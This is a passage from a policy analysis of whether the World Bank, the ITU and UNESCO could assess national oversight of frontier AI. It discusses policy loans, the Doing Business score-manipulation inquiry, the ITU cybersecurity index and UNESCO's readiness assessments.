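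The government has to complete every prior action before the Bank's Board approves the loan. The money then goes into the general budget, so the government could spend it on something unrelated, such as pensions. Bank staff keep tracking results against targets, such as the number of incident reports the new authority receives each year, but the Bank has most of its leverage before approval. A government that passed the law and then gave the authority no staff would keep the money, although the Bank could refuse the next loan.

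The Bank followed its usual timing with a loan to the Philippines. Its Board approved $750 million for digital transformation on November 12, 2024, after the government had taken the required prior actions, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines to accelerate digital shift with new World Bank loan* (2024). By late August 2025, the Bank had paid out $706.65 million and rated progress as satisfactory, according to Manila Bulletin's *Konektadong Pinoy advances digital transformation in Philippines* (2025). The Bank also welcomed a new law that opens the country's internet market to more companies, but the law took effect about nine months after the Board's approval, so its passage can't have been a prior action for this loan.

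The Bank funds AI itself through loans for specific projects. Mauritania, for example, has agreed with the Bank on extra funding for AI data infrastructure and training, according to iAfrica. A project loan can equip a data centre, but it usually doesn't require the country to pass a new law.

The Bank Information Center's *Open Letter to Bank President Banga on DPF* complains that consultation on policy loans sometimes doesn't happen or leaves no record. If a club's standard entered national law through such a loan, the finance ministry might be the only body in the country that had discussed it.

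In developing countries, the Bank also carries out FSAP reviews jointly with the IMF. IMF staff focus on financial stability, while Bank staff focus on financial development, such as access to credit. The IMF reviews rich countries alone. The Bank could therefore help examine how Kenya's supervisors handle AI in banks and offer a policy loan to fix any problems found, but it would not take part in the same review of France.

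### The bar on politics

The Bank's founding treaty is stricter about politics than the Fund's. Article IV, Section 10 of the World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* forbids the Bank from interfering in a member's political affairs or letting a member's political character influence its decisions, for which "only economic considerations shall be relevant". Under Article I, reprinted in the Government of Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act* (1985), the Bank's purpose is to help members develop by facilitating productive investment.

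The Bank's prohibition on political activity has not kept it out of lawmaking. The legal memorandum *Issues of "Governance" in Borrowing Members* acknowledged that the Bank had traditionally treated political considerations as irrelevant, but suggested that this might be changing. In June 1995, several of the Bank's directors noted that its documents increasingly contained political judgments about borrowers. They asked the General Counsel where the boundary lay, and he replied in *Prohibition of Political Activities in the Bank's Work* (reprinted 2003). The Bank's lawyers have generally allowed staff to consider a political matter if it has a clear economic effect. On that basis, the Bank has lent for reforms of courts and civil services.

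An AI law could pass this test if its purpose were to attract investment. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that companies and governments hesitate to use AI when they can't tell what the rules are or who is responsible for harm. In a survey of senior officials in 58 economies, about 43 percent of those from poorer countries cited missing policies and standards as a key constraint on their government's use of AI.

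The argument is weaker for the sample standard's rules on model weights and on stopping a release. These rules are mainly meant to prevent a catastrophe that could happen anywhere, and a poor country might attract more investment without them. The Bank would have to show an economic benefit to the borrower, just as the Fund would have to show a threat to economic stability.

Section 10 is also a problem if the club consists of political allies. Suppose a group led by the United States wrote the standard and sold AI chips only to countries that met it. Accepting the standard would then partly mean taking sides, and China's director could object that the Bank was rewarding borrowers for their political character. That objection would be much weaker if China had helped write the standard.

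### What the Bank knows about AI rules

Most of the Bank's AI work concerns access and use. Its *Data and AI* notes that more than 2 billion people are still offline and that low-income countries account for less than one percent of ChatGPT use. *Emerging Technologies* describes work on data centres, cloud services and the foundations a country needs for AI. In the 2026 report, the Bank advises most developing countries to adopt existing AI systems and adapt them to local needs, since they can benefit without building frontier models.

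The Bank has some experience assessing regulators. In 2025 it assessed 53 economies with a toolkit called GRIDMAP, which covers the legal framework, institutions and enforcement of rules for digital markets. It found that countries in every income group fell short of the minimum needed to enforce data protection, even where their laws were good. In a separate survey, 43 percent of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were sufficient, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries.

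An assessor of AI oversight would need to compare law with practice in the same way. But the regulators filled in the GRIDMAP questionnaire themselves, which may be adequate for a survey of needs but would be a poor basis for deciding who gets a loan or a shipment of chips.

The Bank's own advice also makes it awkward to prescribe an AI law. In the 2026 report, its staff conclude that no single best practice exists for governing AI and that it is too early to recommend a general AI law to all developing countries. Only six economies outside the EU had enacted one. The staff warn against "isomorphic mimicry", or copying another country's rules without the capacity to enforce them. A prior action that required only the passage of a law would encourage such copying.

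The same report, however, encourages development banks to spread AI governance norms through their loans and advice. It recommends that countries share a minimum set of safeguards and keep different laws beyond that. A club's standard could form part of that minimum, although the Bank's staff mainly have in mind human rights and rules that work across borders.

Of the Bank's work, financial supervision is the closest to the Fund's specialty. Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision*, surveyed 27 financial authorities in emerging and developing economies, 17 of them in Africa. Most were at an early stage of using AI in their own work, and none of the African authorities used it for core supervision. Most could also do little to monitor how banks use AI or how it affects customers, and many, especially in Africa, struggled to hire people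 with the right skills. These findings suggest that a user state's bank supervisor probably couldn't oversee frontier models as well.

None of these diagnostics covers any of the sample standard's four requirements. The Bank would have to write new questions and hire people who could judge the answers.

### The ranking that governments tried to climb

For most of two decades, the Bank ran a far more influential diagnostic. *Doing Business* scored countries on how easily a local company could start up, get a building permit, borrow, pay taxes and so on. Staff asked lawyers, accountants and other local experts how the rules applied to a standard imaginary company. They counted procedures, days and costs, and lower numbers earned better scores. The data first appeared online in 2002, and the first full ranking came out in 2006.

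The ranking mainly measured what the law required. Critics compared it with surveys of companies and found large differences. Some companies in countries that ranked poorly for construction permits got permits faster than companies in countries that ranked well.

Governments nevertheless cared a great deal about their ranking. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, set a target of 20th place by 2018, up from 120th in 2011. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) asked whether the publicity changed regulation, an area where the Bank had no explicit mandate.

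They first compared four measures of the difficulty of starting a business in 134 countries, before and after 2006. All four improved after the full ranking appeared, but they had already been improving before it. After allowing for that trend, only two still showed a break. The number of procedures fell by about 2 percent and the cost by about 5 percent, and both results are statistically weak. A sharp break in 2006 was unlikely because the Bank had introduced its scores gradually.

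By 2015, more than 50 countries had committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places in the rankings, while the others made 1.2 reforms a year and fell 13 places. Governments that were keen on reform were presumably more likely to set up a committee, so the committees may not have caused the whole difference. But each reform in the countries with committees also raised their ranking by 1.03 places, compared with 0.55 elsewhere, which suggests that officials chose reforms for their effect on the score.

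The researchers then ran an experiment with 150 investment professionals in the United States. All read the same economic facts about an unnamed country, which were based on India's. One group also learned that the country ranked 30th in *Doing Business*, another that it ranked 130th, and a control group saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, the group that saw 30th place was 1.1 points more willing to recommend an investment than the group that saw 130th. The control group was about as willing as the group that saw the good rank, so the difference came mainly from the bad rank discouraging investment.

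Real investors have much more information than the four economic facts and a rank used in the experiment, but it suggests why a government that never borrows from the Bank might still fear a low score. Some governments had a more direct reason, because an American aid agency, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, used parts of the index when it awarded money. A club could attach rewards to a Bank score on AI oversight in the same way. Doshi and colleagues took no position on whether the reforms were good, and a government could also improve an AI score by passing laws that nobody enforces.

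### How Bank officials changed the scores

Doubts about the ranking became public in January 2018, when Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, apologised to Chile, whose rank had fallen under a socialist president and risen under a conservative one. Researchers at the Center for Global Development recalculated the rankings with a consistent method and sample, and concluded that changes in the Bank's method had caused almost all of the movement. Their finding does not prove that anyone intended to move Chile's rank. An assessor of frontier AI would have to revise its criteria often to keep up with the technology, and each revision could change countries' grades even if their compliance had stayed the same.

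In June 2020, staff reported irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions of *Doing Business*. The Bank paused the publication and later hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who was responsible. The firm reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. The account below comes from its report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021).

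In 2017, the Bank was asking its members for more capital, and Chinese officials were complaining that the ranking ignored their reforms. That October, the final draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th, down from 78th. China's score had improved, but less than the scores of countries near it. Aides to Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president, had the team recalculate China's position with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted it to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive and now head of the IMF, ruled this out for political reasons.

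The team considered using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, but the same change would have lifted other countries too. Finally, a few of its leaders worked with Simeon Djankov, a founder of the ranking and an adviser to Georgieva, to find data points they could plausibly defend changing. They altered three, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. China finished 78th, the same as the year before. A senior director recalled that Georgieva thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

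In the draft of the 2020 edition of *Doing Business*, Jordan was first on the list of most-improved countries and Saudi Arabia was second. Djankov told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. A staff member went to Jordan and confirmed that its data were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. One of the changes to Saudi Arabia's data also altered the data of the United Arab Emirates, which had a similar tax. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on how to do better in the report. Djankov also had the team ignore Azerbaijan's reforms on three topics because he suspected the government of influencing the local experts. The team had checked the data and found most of the reforms genuine.

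The people involved dispute parts of this account. Georgieva said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. The IMF's Board reaffirmed its confidence in her in October 2021. Kim suggested that his staff might have mistaken his interest in China's rank for an instruction to raise it. Djankov denied any part in revising the 2018 edition. Machen and colleagues did not accuse Chinese officials of impropriety and found no sign that Kim's office or the Bank's Board was involved in the changes to the 2020 edition.

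The World Bank (2021) closed *Doing Business* on September 16, 2021, the day after the lawyers submitted their report.

The inquiry found problems with four countries' data in two editions, which does not show that the Bank routinely falsified scores. But the Bank failed with a large shareholder whose support it wanted at the time, which is the kind of case that an assessor of frontier AI would most need to get right. The orders came from inside the Bank, and staff obeyed partly because they feared for their jobs. Some of the rules they might have cited against the changes were unwritten.

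The lawyers recommended written procedures, outside audits, protection from the Bank's management and public access to the underlying data. The successor, Business Ready, adopts several of these ideas. It publishes its methods and detailed data so outsiders can reproduce the scores. It surveys both companies and experts, and it does not combine its scores into one overall ranking. The first edition, in October 2024, covered 50 economies.

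Publishing the data is probably the best of these safeguards, because it makes any later change visible. An assessor of frontier AI could publish only some of its data, since much of its evidence would be secret. Dropping the overall ranking removes the number that Bank officials had fought over, but also the one that governments had tried to improve.

### The sample standard in a policy loan

The Bank can reach user states most easily, provided that they are poor enough to borrow. The prior actions for a loan could include a law that bars untested models from the local market, an authority with its own budget, and a requirement that foreign developers report incidents within 15 days. The Bank could verify the law and the budget from public documents, but it couldn't tell whether the tests done abroad were any good.

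Such a law might work. In January 2026, the Philippines used a 2012 cybercrime law to block Grok, an AI assistant from the American company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images without consent. The government lifted the ban five days later, after xAI had strengthened its safeguards. But when a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta in 2025, the company said it might leave the country. The World Bank cites both cases, and the second suggests that a small market could lose access to a model by trying to regulate it.

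The Bank's influence over a country that hosts data centres depends on that country's wealth. India borrows from the Bank, which approved $1.5 billion in policy financing for it in June 2026, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *Development Policy Financing* (2026). The Bank could make a similar loan conditional on security rules and inspections for every site that holds model weights. It could also write security terms into any data centre project it financed directly. The United Arab Emirates is building large data centres too, but it is too rich to need such a loan. The Bank could sell it advice, but after the Saudi case a good score for a paying client would look suspect.

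The World Bank's loans give it no leverage over the states that develop frontier AI. The United States does not borrow from the Bank. China has borrowed for projects, but the sums are tiny relative to its economy, and no plausible loan would persuade it to let outsiders test its models. The Bank could still publish a diagnostic of either country's AI oversight, and investors might read it. But Bank staff would then be grading a government with a seat on their own Board, perhaps while the Bank was asking that government for capital.

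## The International Telecommunication Union

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) began in 1865, when governments needed common rules for telegraph signals that crossed borders. It joined the United Nations system in 1949 and now has 194 member states. Roughly 900 companies, technology groups and universities also take part (Alexander, 2026, *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*). They can help write technical texts, but only states vote on treaties and elect the leadership.

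The ITU makes no loans, so it lacks the leverage that the IMF and the World Bank have over borrowers. However, its ordinary work is technical, and each state has one vote regardless of wealth.

### Radio rules and technical recommendations

The ITU's strictest rules are the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty that divides the radio spectrum among different uses. A government that wants to protect a satellite's frequencies from interference files the details with the ITU, whose staff check them against the treaty and enter them in an international register. The 12-member Radio Regulations Board interprets the rules and settles disputes. States mostly comply because they would suffer from interference themselves. The ITU has no comparable protection to withhold from a state that oversees AI badly.

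Most other ITU standards are voluntary texts called recommendations. Every four years an assembly sets priorities for this work, and the 2024 assembly in New Delhi included AI among them, according to the ITU's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability* (2024). A recommendation then goes through these steps:

1. A state or company proposes the work to a study group, a standing committee of experts on one subject, such as security.
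2. The study group accepts the proposal and appoints an editor. Experts from governments and companies revise the draft over several meetings until they broadly agree.
3. If the text is purely technical, the ITU posts it online for four weeks. It takes effect unless a member raises an objection of substance.
4. If the text has implications for regulation or policy, the ITU consults all member states. At least 70 percent of those that reply must agree to consider it for approval, and no state at the final meeting may oppose it.

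A typical ITU standard is Recommendation Q.4081, which covers how to monitor AI systems that manage traffic and detect faults in telecom networks. The ITU approved it in January 2026 and published it in March, according to CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks*.

Because a frontier AI standard would have implications for regulation, a single government could block it at the final meeting. Even a group of countries that included both the United States and China would need every other delegation at that meeting to accept its text.

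ITU approval of an AI standard would also not establish whether countries comply with it. Governments can choose whether to write an ITU recommendation into law, and the ITU does not send examiners to check whether they have. This seldom matters for networks, because equipment that departs from the standard may not work with other equipment. For example, an ITU recommendation called X.509 defines the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity, and a browser that could not read them would be useless for banking. An AI model would still work without outside testing, so its developer would have no such reason to comply.

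### What the Doha conference decided

The ITU's highest body is its plenipotentiary conference, which meets every four years. It last met in Doha from November 9 to 27, 2026. Representatives of 179 states attended, and 158 signed the Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

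Delegates agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards that make networks more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build AI skills. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists these aims alongside others on submarine cables, disaster warnings and radio for lunar missions, but none of the AI aims involves examining a government.

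The ITU posted provisional Final Acts on the last day, but only authorised users can open them. The latest public version of its main AI resolution, Resolution 214, is therefore the one from the Bucharest conference, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022). It directs the ITU to work on AI related to telecommunications "within its mandate and core competencies", which in practice means using AI to run networks better and building networks that can support AI. The resolution requires the Secretary-General to report every year on the ITU's own activities and invites states to share their experience. It does not assign anyone to assess states, and it does not mention testing models.

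Six proposals to revise the resolution reached the Doha conference. The American proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. In CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, the consultant Anthony Rutkowski criticised this proposal and described the other five as modest. Those five came from African states, European states, Arab states, Australia, and China, India and Vietnam jointly. The 2022 text had itself developed from proposals by the United States, Canada and European governments.

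The published list of priorities still uses the term AI, so the new name was probably not adopted. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether any of the proposed ban survived. The ban would have matched American policy elsewhere. At a summit in New Delhi earlier in 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams.

The ITU's founding treaty is a further obstacle because it confines the organisation to telecommunications. The ITU could probably examine the security of networks that connect data centres, but it would be much harder to argue that a government's power to stop the release of a model is a telecommunications matter. Under the principle of speciality, a resolution could not give the ITU a power that the treaty does not.

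Two-thirds of the delegations can amend the treaty, so the United States has no veto of the kind it holds at the IMF. But an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. In March 2026 the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) opposed any change to the ITU's Constitution and Convention, its two basic texts, and recommended revising resolutions instead.

### The dispute over the internet

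ITU members have already argued for years about whether it should take on the larger subject of internet governance. Private companies, engineers, non-profit groups and governments run much of the internet together. One of the non-profits, ICANN, coordinates domain names. The United States and its allies want to keep this arrangement, while Russia and China have favoured more government control.

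The two sides split at a conference in Dubai in 2012. Governments had met to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on services that cross borders. The new version had articles on network security and spam, and came with a non-binding resolution on the internet. Eighty-nine states signed it, but 55 others, including the United States and the United Kingdom, did not. Many of those 55 still apply the 1988 version.

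The ITU has reviewed the treaty since then without settling its future. Two days before the Doha conference opened, a group of African countries proposed changes to the review process, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Other proposals included opening new treaty negotiations and ending the reviews. The Internet Society, a non-profit group, opposed new negotiations, citing the divisions of 2012. The ITU's closing announcement did not explain how delegates resolved the matter.

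American negotiators also resisted more quietly at the 2022 conference, where they held off more ambitious changes to a resolution on internet networks, according to USCIB, an American business group that had opposed the changes. Alexander argues that the United States has largely won and that the dispute is fading. She managed the American government's handover of its role in ICANN, so she is not a neutral observer, but the leadership elected in Doha supports her reading. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, won a second term as Secretary-General unopposed, and candidates from Estonia, Japan and France won the three posts that direct the ITU's technical bureaus.

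The comparison with AI is imperfect because opponents of a larger ITU role on the internet had working institutions to defend, whereas nobody yet assesses how governments oversee frontier AI. Still, the 2012 vote shows why a majority may not be enough. An AI treaty could attract 89 signatures and be of little use if the states with the main developers did not sign.

### How the ITU scores countries on cybersecurity

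The ITU already grades governments on cybersecurity, a subject close to frontier AI. Its Global Cybersecurity Index, first published in 2015, scores the measures countries have taken against cyberattacks. The fifth and latest edition, the ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), covers 194 countries.

The index has five pillars, each worth 20 points:

- Laws on cybercrime and cybersecurity.
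- Technical bodies, such as a national team that responds to computer incidents.
- National strategies and the agencies that carry them out.
- Training, education and public awareness.
- Cooperation between agencies, companies and countries.

Each government names an official, called a focal point, to answer an online questionnaire and attach evidence, which can be a document, web link, video or photograph. For the 2024 edition, 172 countries named a focal point and 152 submitted a questionnaire. ITU staff completed questionnaires for the remaining countries from public sources and sent the drafts to those governments for correction. Staff then checked whether each piece of evidence was relevant to its question, asked for anything missing and returned the answers for final approval. By the ITU's count, more than 30,000 web links and 1,000 PDF files were reviewed for the report.

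Each answer earns 1 point, half a point or nothing. The score for a pillar is a weighted average of the answers, multiplied by 20:

$$P = 20\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i q_i$$

Here *n* is the number of questions in the pillar, *q* is the score for an answer, and *w* is the weight of the question. The weights in a pillar add up to 1. A country's total is the sum of its five pillar scores.

A group of 140 experts recommended the weights. Each received a fixed budget of points to divide among the questions in their field, and the ITU used the averages. It withheld the weights from governments while it collected data so that they would not tailor their answers. But about 90 percent of the experts worked for governments, according to the ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). Officials from the countries under assessment therefore had most of the influence over the weights.

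Earlier editions of the cybersecurity index ranked countries. In 2022 the member states told the ITU to replace the ranks with tiers, which removed much of the kind of competition that had driven governments to improve their *Doing Business* scores. A country now needs 95 points for tier 1, 85 for tier 2, 55 for tier 3 and 20 for tier 4. The ITU placed 46 countries in tier 1. Another 105 were in tiers 3 and 4, according to The New Times' *Rwanda has shined in new cybersecurity index*.

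The average score was 65.7, and the ITU reports growth of 27 percent since 2020. Some of that growth may come from changes to the questions and weights between editions. Countries did best on laws and worst on technical measures and training. Nigeria received 19.52 of the 20 points for laws but reached only tier 3, according to Nairametrics' *ITU lists Nigeria among tier-3 countries in Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024). The index can therefore distinguish a country with good laws from one that also has response teams and training programmes.

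The ITU's scores do not show whether a country's measures work. The ITU does not assess how a government applies its laws, and it warns readers not to conclude that a country with a high score is more secure. A government gets a zero for a question if it sends no evidence and staff find none elsewhere. But the government chooses which documents to send, and one relevant document can be enough for full marks.

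Outsiders can't check the scores because the ITU publishes them but keeps the evidence confidential. No country may dispute another's score. Secrecy might make governments more willing to send sensitive files about frontier AI, but the public would have to trust that ITU staff had read them properly. After the *Doing Business* scandal, by contrast, the World Bank published the detailed data behind its new scores.

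Averaging is also a problem for a safety standard because it lets a country offset a poor result in one area with good results in others. This is tolerable in cybersecurity, but a country with no power to stop a dangerous release should not be able to make up the lost points with an awareness campaign.

The sixth edition is under way. The ITU asked governments to name their focal points by June 30, 2026, with data collection to follow. The previous round took more than a year from the first invitations to publication, so new results are unlikely before 2027.

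### What ITU experts know about AI

The ITU has more than 470 AI standards and related publications finished or in development, according to its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). Most of the work the report describes concerns networks, video, smart cities and other uses of AI. One study group is writing standards on the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. These standards cover threats, trust and ways to establish an agent's identity. The identity standards could help an authority trace which agent caused an incident, which would be useful in incident reports.

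None of the listed projects tests a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. An engineer who can measure whether AI improves a phone network may not know how to judge a developer's tests for help with biological weapons. Like the IMF, the ITU would have to borrow that expertise from AI safety institutes. It has good access to companies, which already sit in its study groups, but they send experts there to agree on standards, not to open their models to inspection.

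The ITU also has an AI Readiness programme, whose toolkit assesses how well fields such as farming or health can use AI. It has not produced a set of country grades. UNESCO's readiness method, by contrast, assesses countries. The ITU's AI Landscape Survey comes closer to this by collecting information on national AI policies, infrastructure and training needs. The ITU launched the second edition in November 2025 and was still analysing the answers in March 2026. The survey is meant to help the ITU plan its own training and does not grade governments.

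The organisation's other AI work consists mostly of meetings and courses. It helps organise the UN dialogue on AI governance, and it has trained officials from dozens of countries to draft five-year plans for governing AI. A user state with no AI authority could benefit from such a course. The ITU has asked its Council for more money to continue these activities, which suggests it could not take on a new assessment within its present budget.

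### What a low score costs

A country with a poor score in the cybersecurity index faces no fine, loan condition or loss of membership rights. The main consequence is embarrassment, which the index's tiers reduce by grouping countries with 56 and 84 points together. Newspapers in Rwanda and Nigeria reported their countries' results, and the ITU learned that some governments use measures from the index in their national plans. This shows that officials take notice of the index, but not that they would adopt an expensive rule to reach a higher tier.

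The ITU offers governments help instead of penalties. It assists with cybersecurity strategies, practice drills and national response teams, all of which can raise a country's score. Poorer countries may value this help, but the same bureau both advises governments and grades them, as the World Bank did with Saudi Arabia.

A club could make an ITU score on AI more consequential, for example by refusing to sell advanced chips to countries in the bottom two tiers. Governments would then have a strong reason to care about their scores, and also to exaggerate in their questionnaire answers. The United States, which has a seat on the ITU's Council and is home to the world's leading AI companies, would have little to lose from a low score unless other countries acted on it together.

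### The sample standard as a questionnaire

Suppose the ITU turned the sample standard into a sixth pillar with four equally weighted questions and kept its present scoring method. The developer state has laws on all four subjects. The data-centre state has no rule on testing because nobody trains models there, and its security rules are still a draft. The user state allows only models tested abroad, but has no security rules because it has no relevant data centres.

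| Question | Developer state | Data-centre state | User state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law require outside testing? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Does the law require incident reports within 15 days? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can an authority stop a release or bar a model? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do security rules cover sites that hold model weights? | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Points out of 20 | 20 | 12.5 | 15 |

The questionnaire would correctly show that the data-centre state has not finished its security rules, which is the most important gap in the three countries' laws. The user state would also lose points for not protecting weights it does not hold. The ITU could fix that by allowing "not applicable" as an answer, but governments would then have a reason to overuse it.

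The developer state's perfect score would be misleading because it would receive that score for its statutes alone, no matter how late incident reports arrived and even if the authority had never used its powers. The user state would get its point for incident reports even if every foreign developer ignored its letters. This scoring is fairer to the user state than an audit of results would be, but other countries couldn't tell from it whether incidents become known.

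The ITU could add questions about practice, such as whether the authority inspected a data centre in the past year. Under the present rules, a government with ten data centres would earn the same mark for one inspection report as for reports on all ten. As evidence of outside testing, the government could send a tester's findings in confidence. ITU staff would confirm that the findings described a pre-release test of the right model, but they could not tell whether the test was thorough enough.

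The method would still be useful for finding countries with no law or authority. It also covers far more countries in one round than the IMF's financial sector assessments do in a year. If a government refused to answer, staff could still score its published laws, so the results would include even a country that develops frontier AI and won't cooperate.

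## UNESCO and its AI readiness assessments

The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) produced the first worldwide text on the ethics of AI. It helps governments apply that text through the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), a long questionnaire about a country's laws, schools, economy and infrastructure. A RAM ends in a written report with recommendations but no score, whereas the ITU turns countries' cybersecurity answers into points.

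### The 2021 Recommendation

UNESCO's General Conference, where every member has a vote, commissioned the text in 2019 and adopted it on November 23, 2021. All 193 members at the time accepted it, but only 102 had taken part in the meetings that negotiated the draft, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021). The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and attended the meetings as an observer.

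UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) asks members to apply it "on a voluntary basis". Its members could have adopted a convention, which binds the states that ratify it, but they chose this weaker form. UNESCO's constitution still requires them to report on what they have done about recommendations when the General Conference asks. Governments write these reports themselves and face few consequences for late or empty ones.

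Most of the Recommendation's 141 paragraphs concern human rights, education, culture, gender equality and the environment, but a few come close to the sample standard. Paragraph 51 calls for AI systems that may threaten human rights to be tested broadly before they reach the market, although the developers may run the tests themselves. Paragraph 53 adds external review. Paragraph 64 calls for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that someone can determine how far a system complies. Under paragraph 120, developers from countries with ethical standards should respect those standards when they export, which would help a user state.

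None of these paragraphs makes UNESCO the judge of compliance, and nothing in the text lets it assess an unwilling state. Under paragraph 64, states, international organisations and "other relevant bodies" share the work on safety standards. Under paragraph 131, each government does the monitoring and UNESCO offers help. The RAM comes from paragraph 49, which provides for a method to assist "interested" member states.

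UNESCO's treaty would also limit a stricter role. The organisation exists to promote peace through education, science, culture and communication, and paragraph 1 confines the Recommendation to ethical issues within that mandate. UNESCO could probably argue that "science" covers how a government checks safety tests, but it would have a much harder time making that case for guards and locks at a data centre.

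### From the request to the roadmap

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) sets out the assessment procedure, which each country may adapt. An assessment starts when a government requests one or a UNESCO field office suggests one. UNESCO then seeks the backing of senior politicians, because the work requires documents from several ministries.

The next step is to form a national team, which should include officials from the ministry in charge of AI and from other ministries, a UNESCO specialist, academics, and representatives of civil society and business. An independent consultant or research organisation does most of the work and combines the team's contributions. UNESCO trains the team at a launch event. About 80 people attended Kazakhstan's launch in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India.

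The team then answers the questionnaire. UNESCO fills in some of the figures from public databases, and the team may leave questions blank as long as it covers every category. There is a workshop halfway through to find missing data, and UNESCO suggests going back to the senior politicians if a ministry is slow to supply the data. At a closing workshop, the team presents a draft report to a wider group and collects comments.

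UNESCO publishes the final report on its online observatory. The report contains a roadmap of reforms, which UNESCO designs in consultation with the government to reflect "the priorities of the country". Validation consists mainly of feedback from people in the country. UNESCO (2025) mentions a "global peer review" of some reports at its 2025 forum on AI ethics, but the published procedure has no step at which outsiders recheck the evidence, as FATF members do when they review a report.

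The government decides whether to follow up. It may ask UNESCO to repeat the assessment and track progress on the roadmap, but the procedure sets no date for this. UNESCO may also be poorly equipped to press its members for follow-up. *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026), a report by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, found that UNESCO has no central system for tracking decisions and that this weakens accountability.

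### What the questionnaire covers

More than 20 outside experts helped UNESCO's staff choose the questions, which fall under five dimensions. The examples below illustrate their range.

- **Legal:** whether the national AI strategy has a budget, and whether regulators or courts can demand information about an AI system's inner workings.
- **Social and cultural:** the gap between men's and women's internet use, and whether data exist to train AI in the country's indigenous languages.
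- **Scientific and educational:** spending on research, and the number of Kaggle grandmasters per person. Kaggle is a website that runs data science competitions.
- **Economic:** the share of job advertisements that require AI skills, and how much companies spend on AI services.
- **Technical:** the share of people with electricity, and the distance to the nearest data centre.

For almost every law or policy, UNESCO also asks whether anyone has assessed how well it works. This goes a little further than the ITU's cybersecurity index, in which a government can earn full marks just for having a statute. But the team only has to find out whether such an assessment exists, not carry one out.

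None of the indicators covers tests of frontier models, deadlines for incident reports, the power to stop a release or the security of model weights. Answers to the most closely related questions would leave out most of what an assessor needs to know.

| Requirement in the sample standard | Closest item in the RAM | What the answer would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Does the AI strategy require impact assessments before deployment in certain domains? | Who tests, and for which dangers |
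| Incident reports within 15 days | Does a law or policy provide for monitoring and redress of harm from AI? | Who must report, to whom and by when |
| Authority able to stop a release | Can regulators or courts request information about AI systems? | Whether they can act on the information |
| Security of data centres with weights | The country's general cybersecurity score | Everything about the sites themselves |

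Even the cybersecurity score is a weak substitute. UNESCO takes it from Comparitech, a consumer website that reviews security products, rather than from the ITU's index.

The omissions partly reflect the RAM's age. UNESCO launched it on December 13, 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few governments had heard of frontier AI. UNESCO also designed it for a different purpose, to find out what a country needs to use AI ethically. A government that buys AI for its hospitals can learn a lot from questions about data protection and public procurement.

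### How far the assessments have spread

About 50 countries were working on a RAM when Chile's report came out in 2024. By November 2025, UNESCO put the number at more than 70. That number counts assessments under way and does not show how many have led to a report.

UNESCO's readiness assessments have produced findings for at least ten countries: Bahrain, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Chile, El Salvador, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa. The number is probably higher, since UNESCO has commissioned a synthesis of completed assessments. Neither the United States nor China is among these ten.

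Donors pay for most of the assessments. UNESCO lists projects for 15 countries funded by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, 24 funded by Japan, and 18 funded by the European Commission. If no country appears twice, these three donors account for 57 of the 70 or so assessments. Japan's money goes mainly to Africa and small island states. So the list of assessed countries partly reflects where donors want to help, and would look quite different if UNESCO had chosen the countries that matter most for frontier AI.

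### Chile

Chile was the first country to complete a RAM. The work had four phases and took less than a year, according to indicelatam.cl's *RAM Methodology*. The McGovern Foundation supported the work as part of a project that also included Brazil, Senegal and Morocco. The acknowledgements in UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* show that UNESCO hired Foresight, a Chilean consulting firm, which prepared the diagnosis and drafted the text.

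A commission of officials from several ministries used the questionnaire to examine AI within the state. Workshops in six regions then brought together 300 people from different sectors, and ministries reviewed the roadmap at the end. The government therefore supplied much of the evidence and could comment on the conclusions. The procedure would have let it remove an embarrassing finding without difficulty, though nothing suggests that it did.

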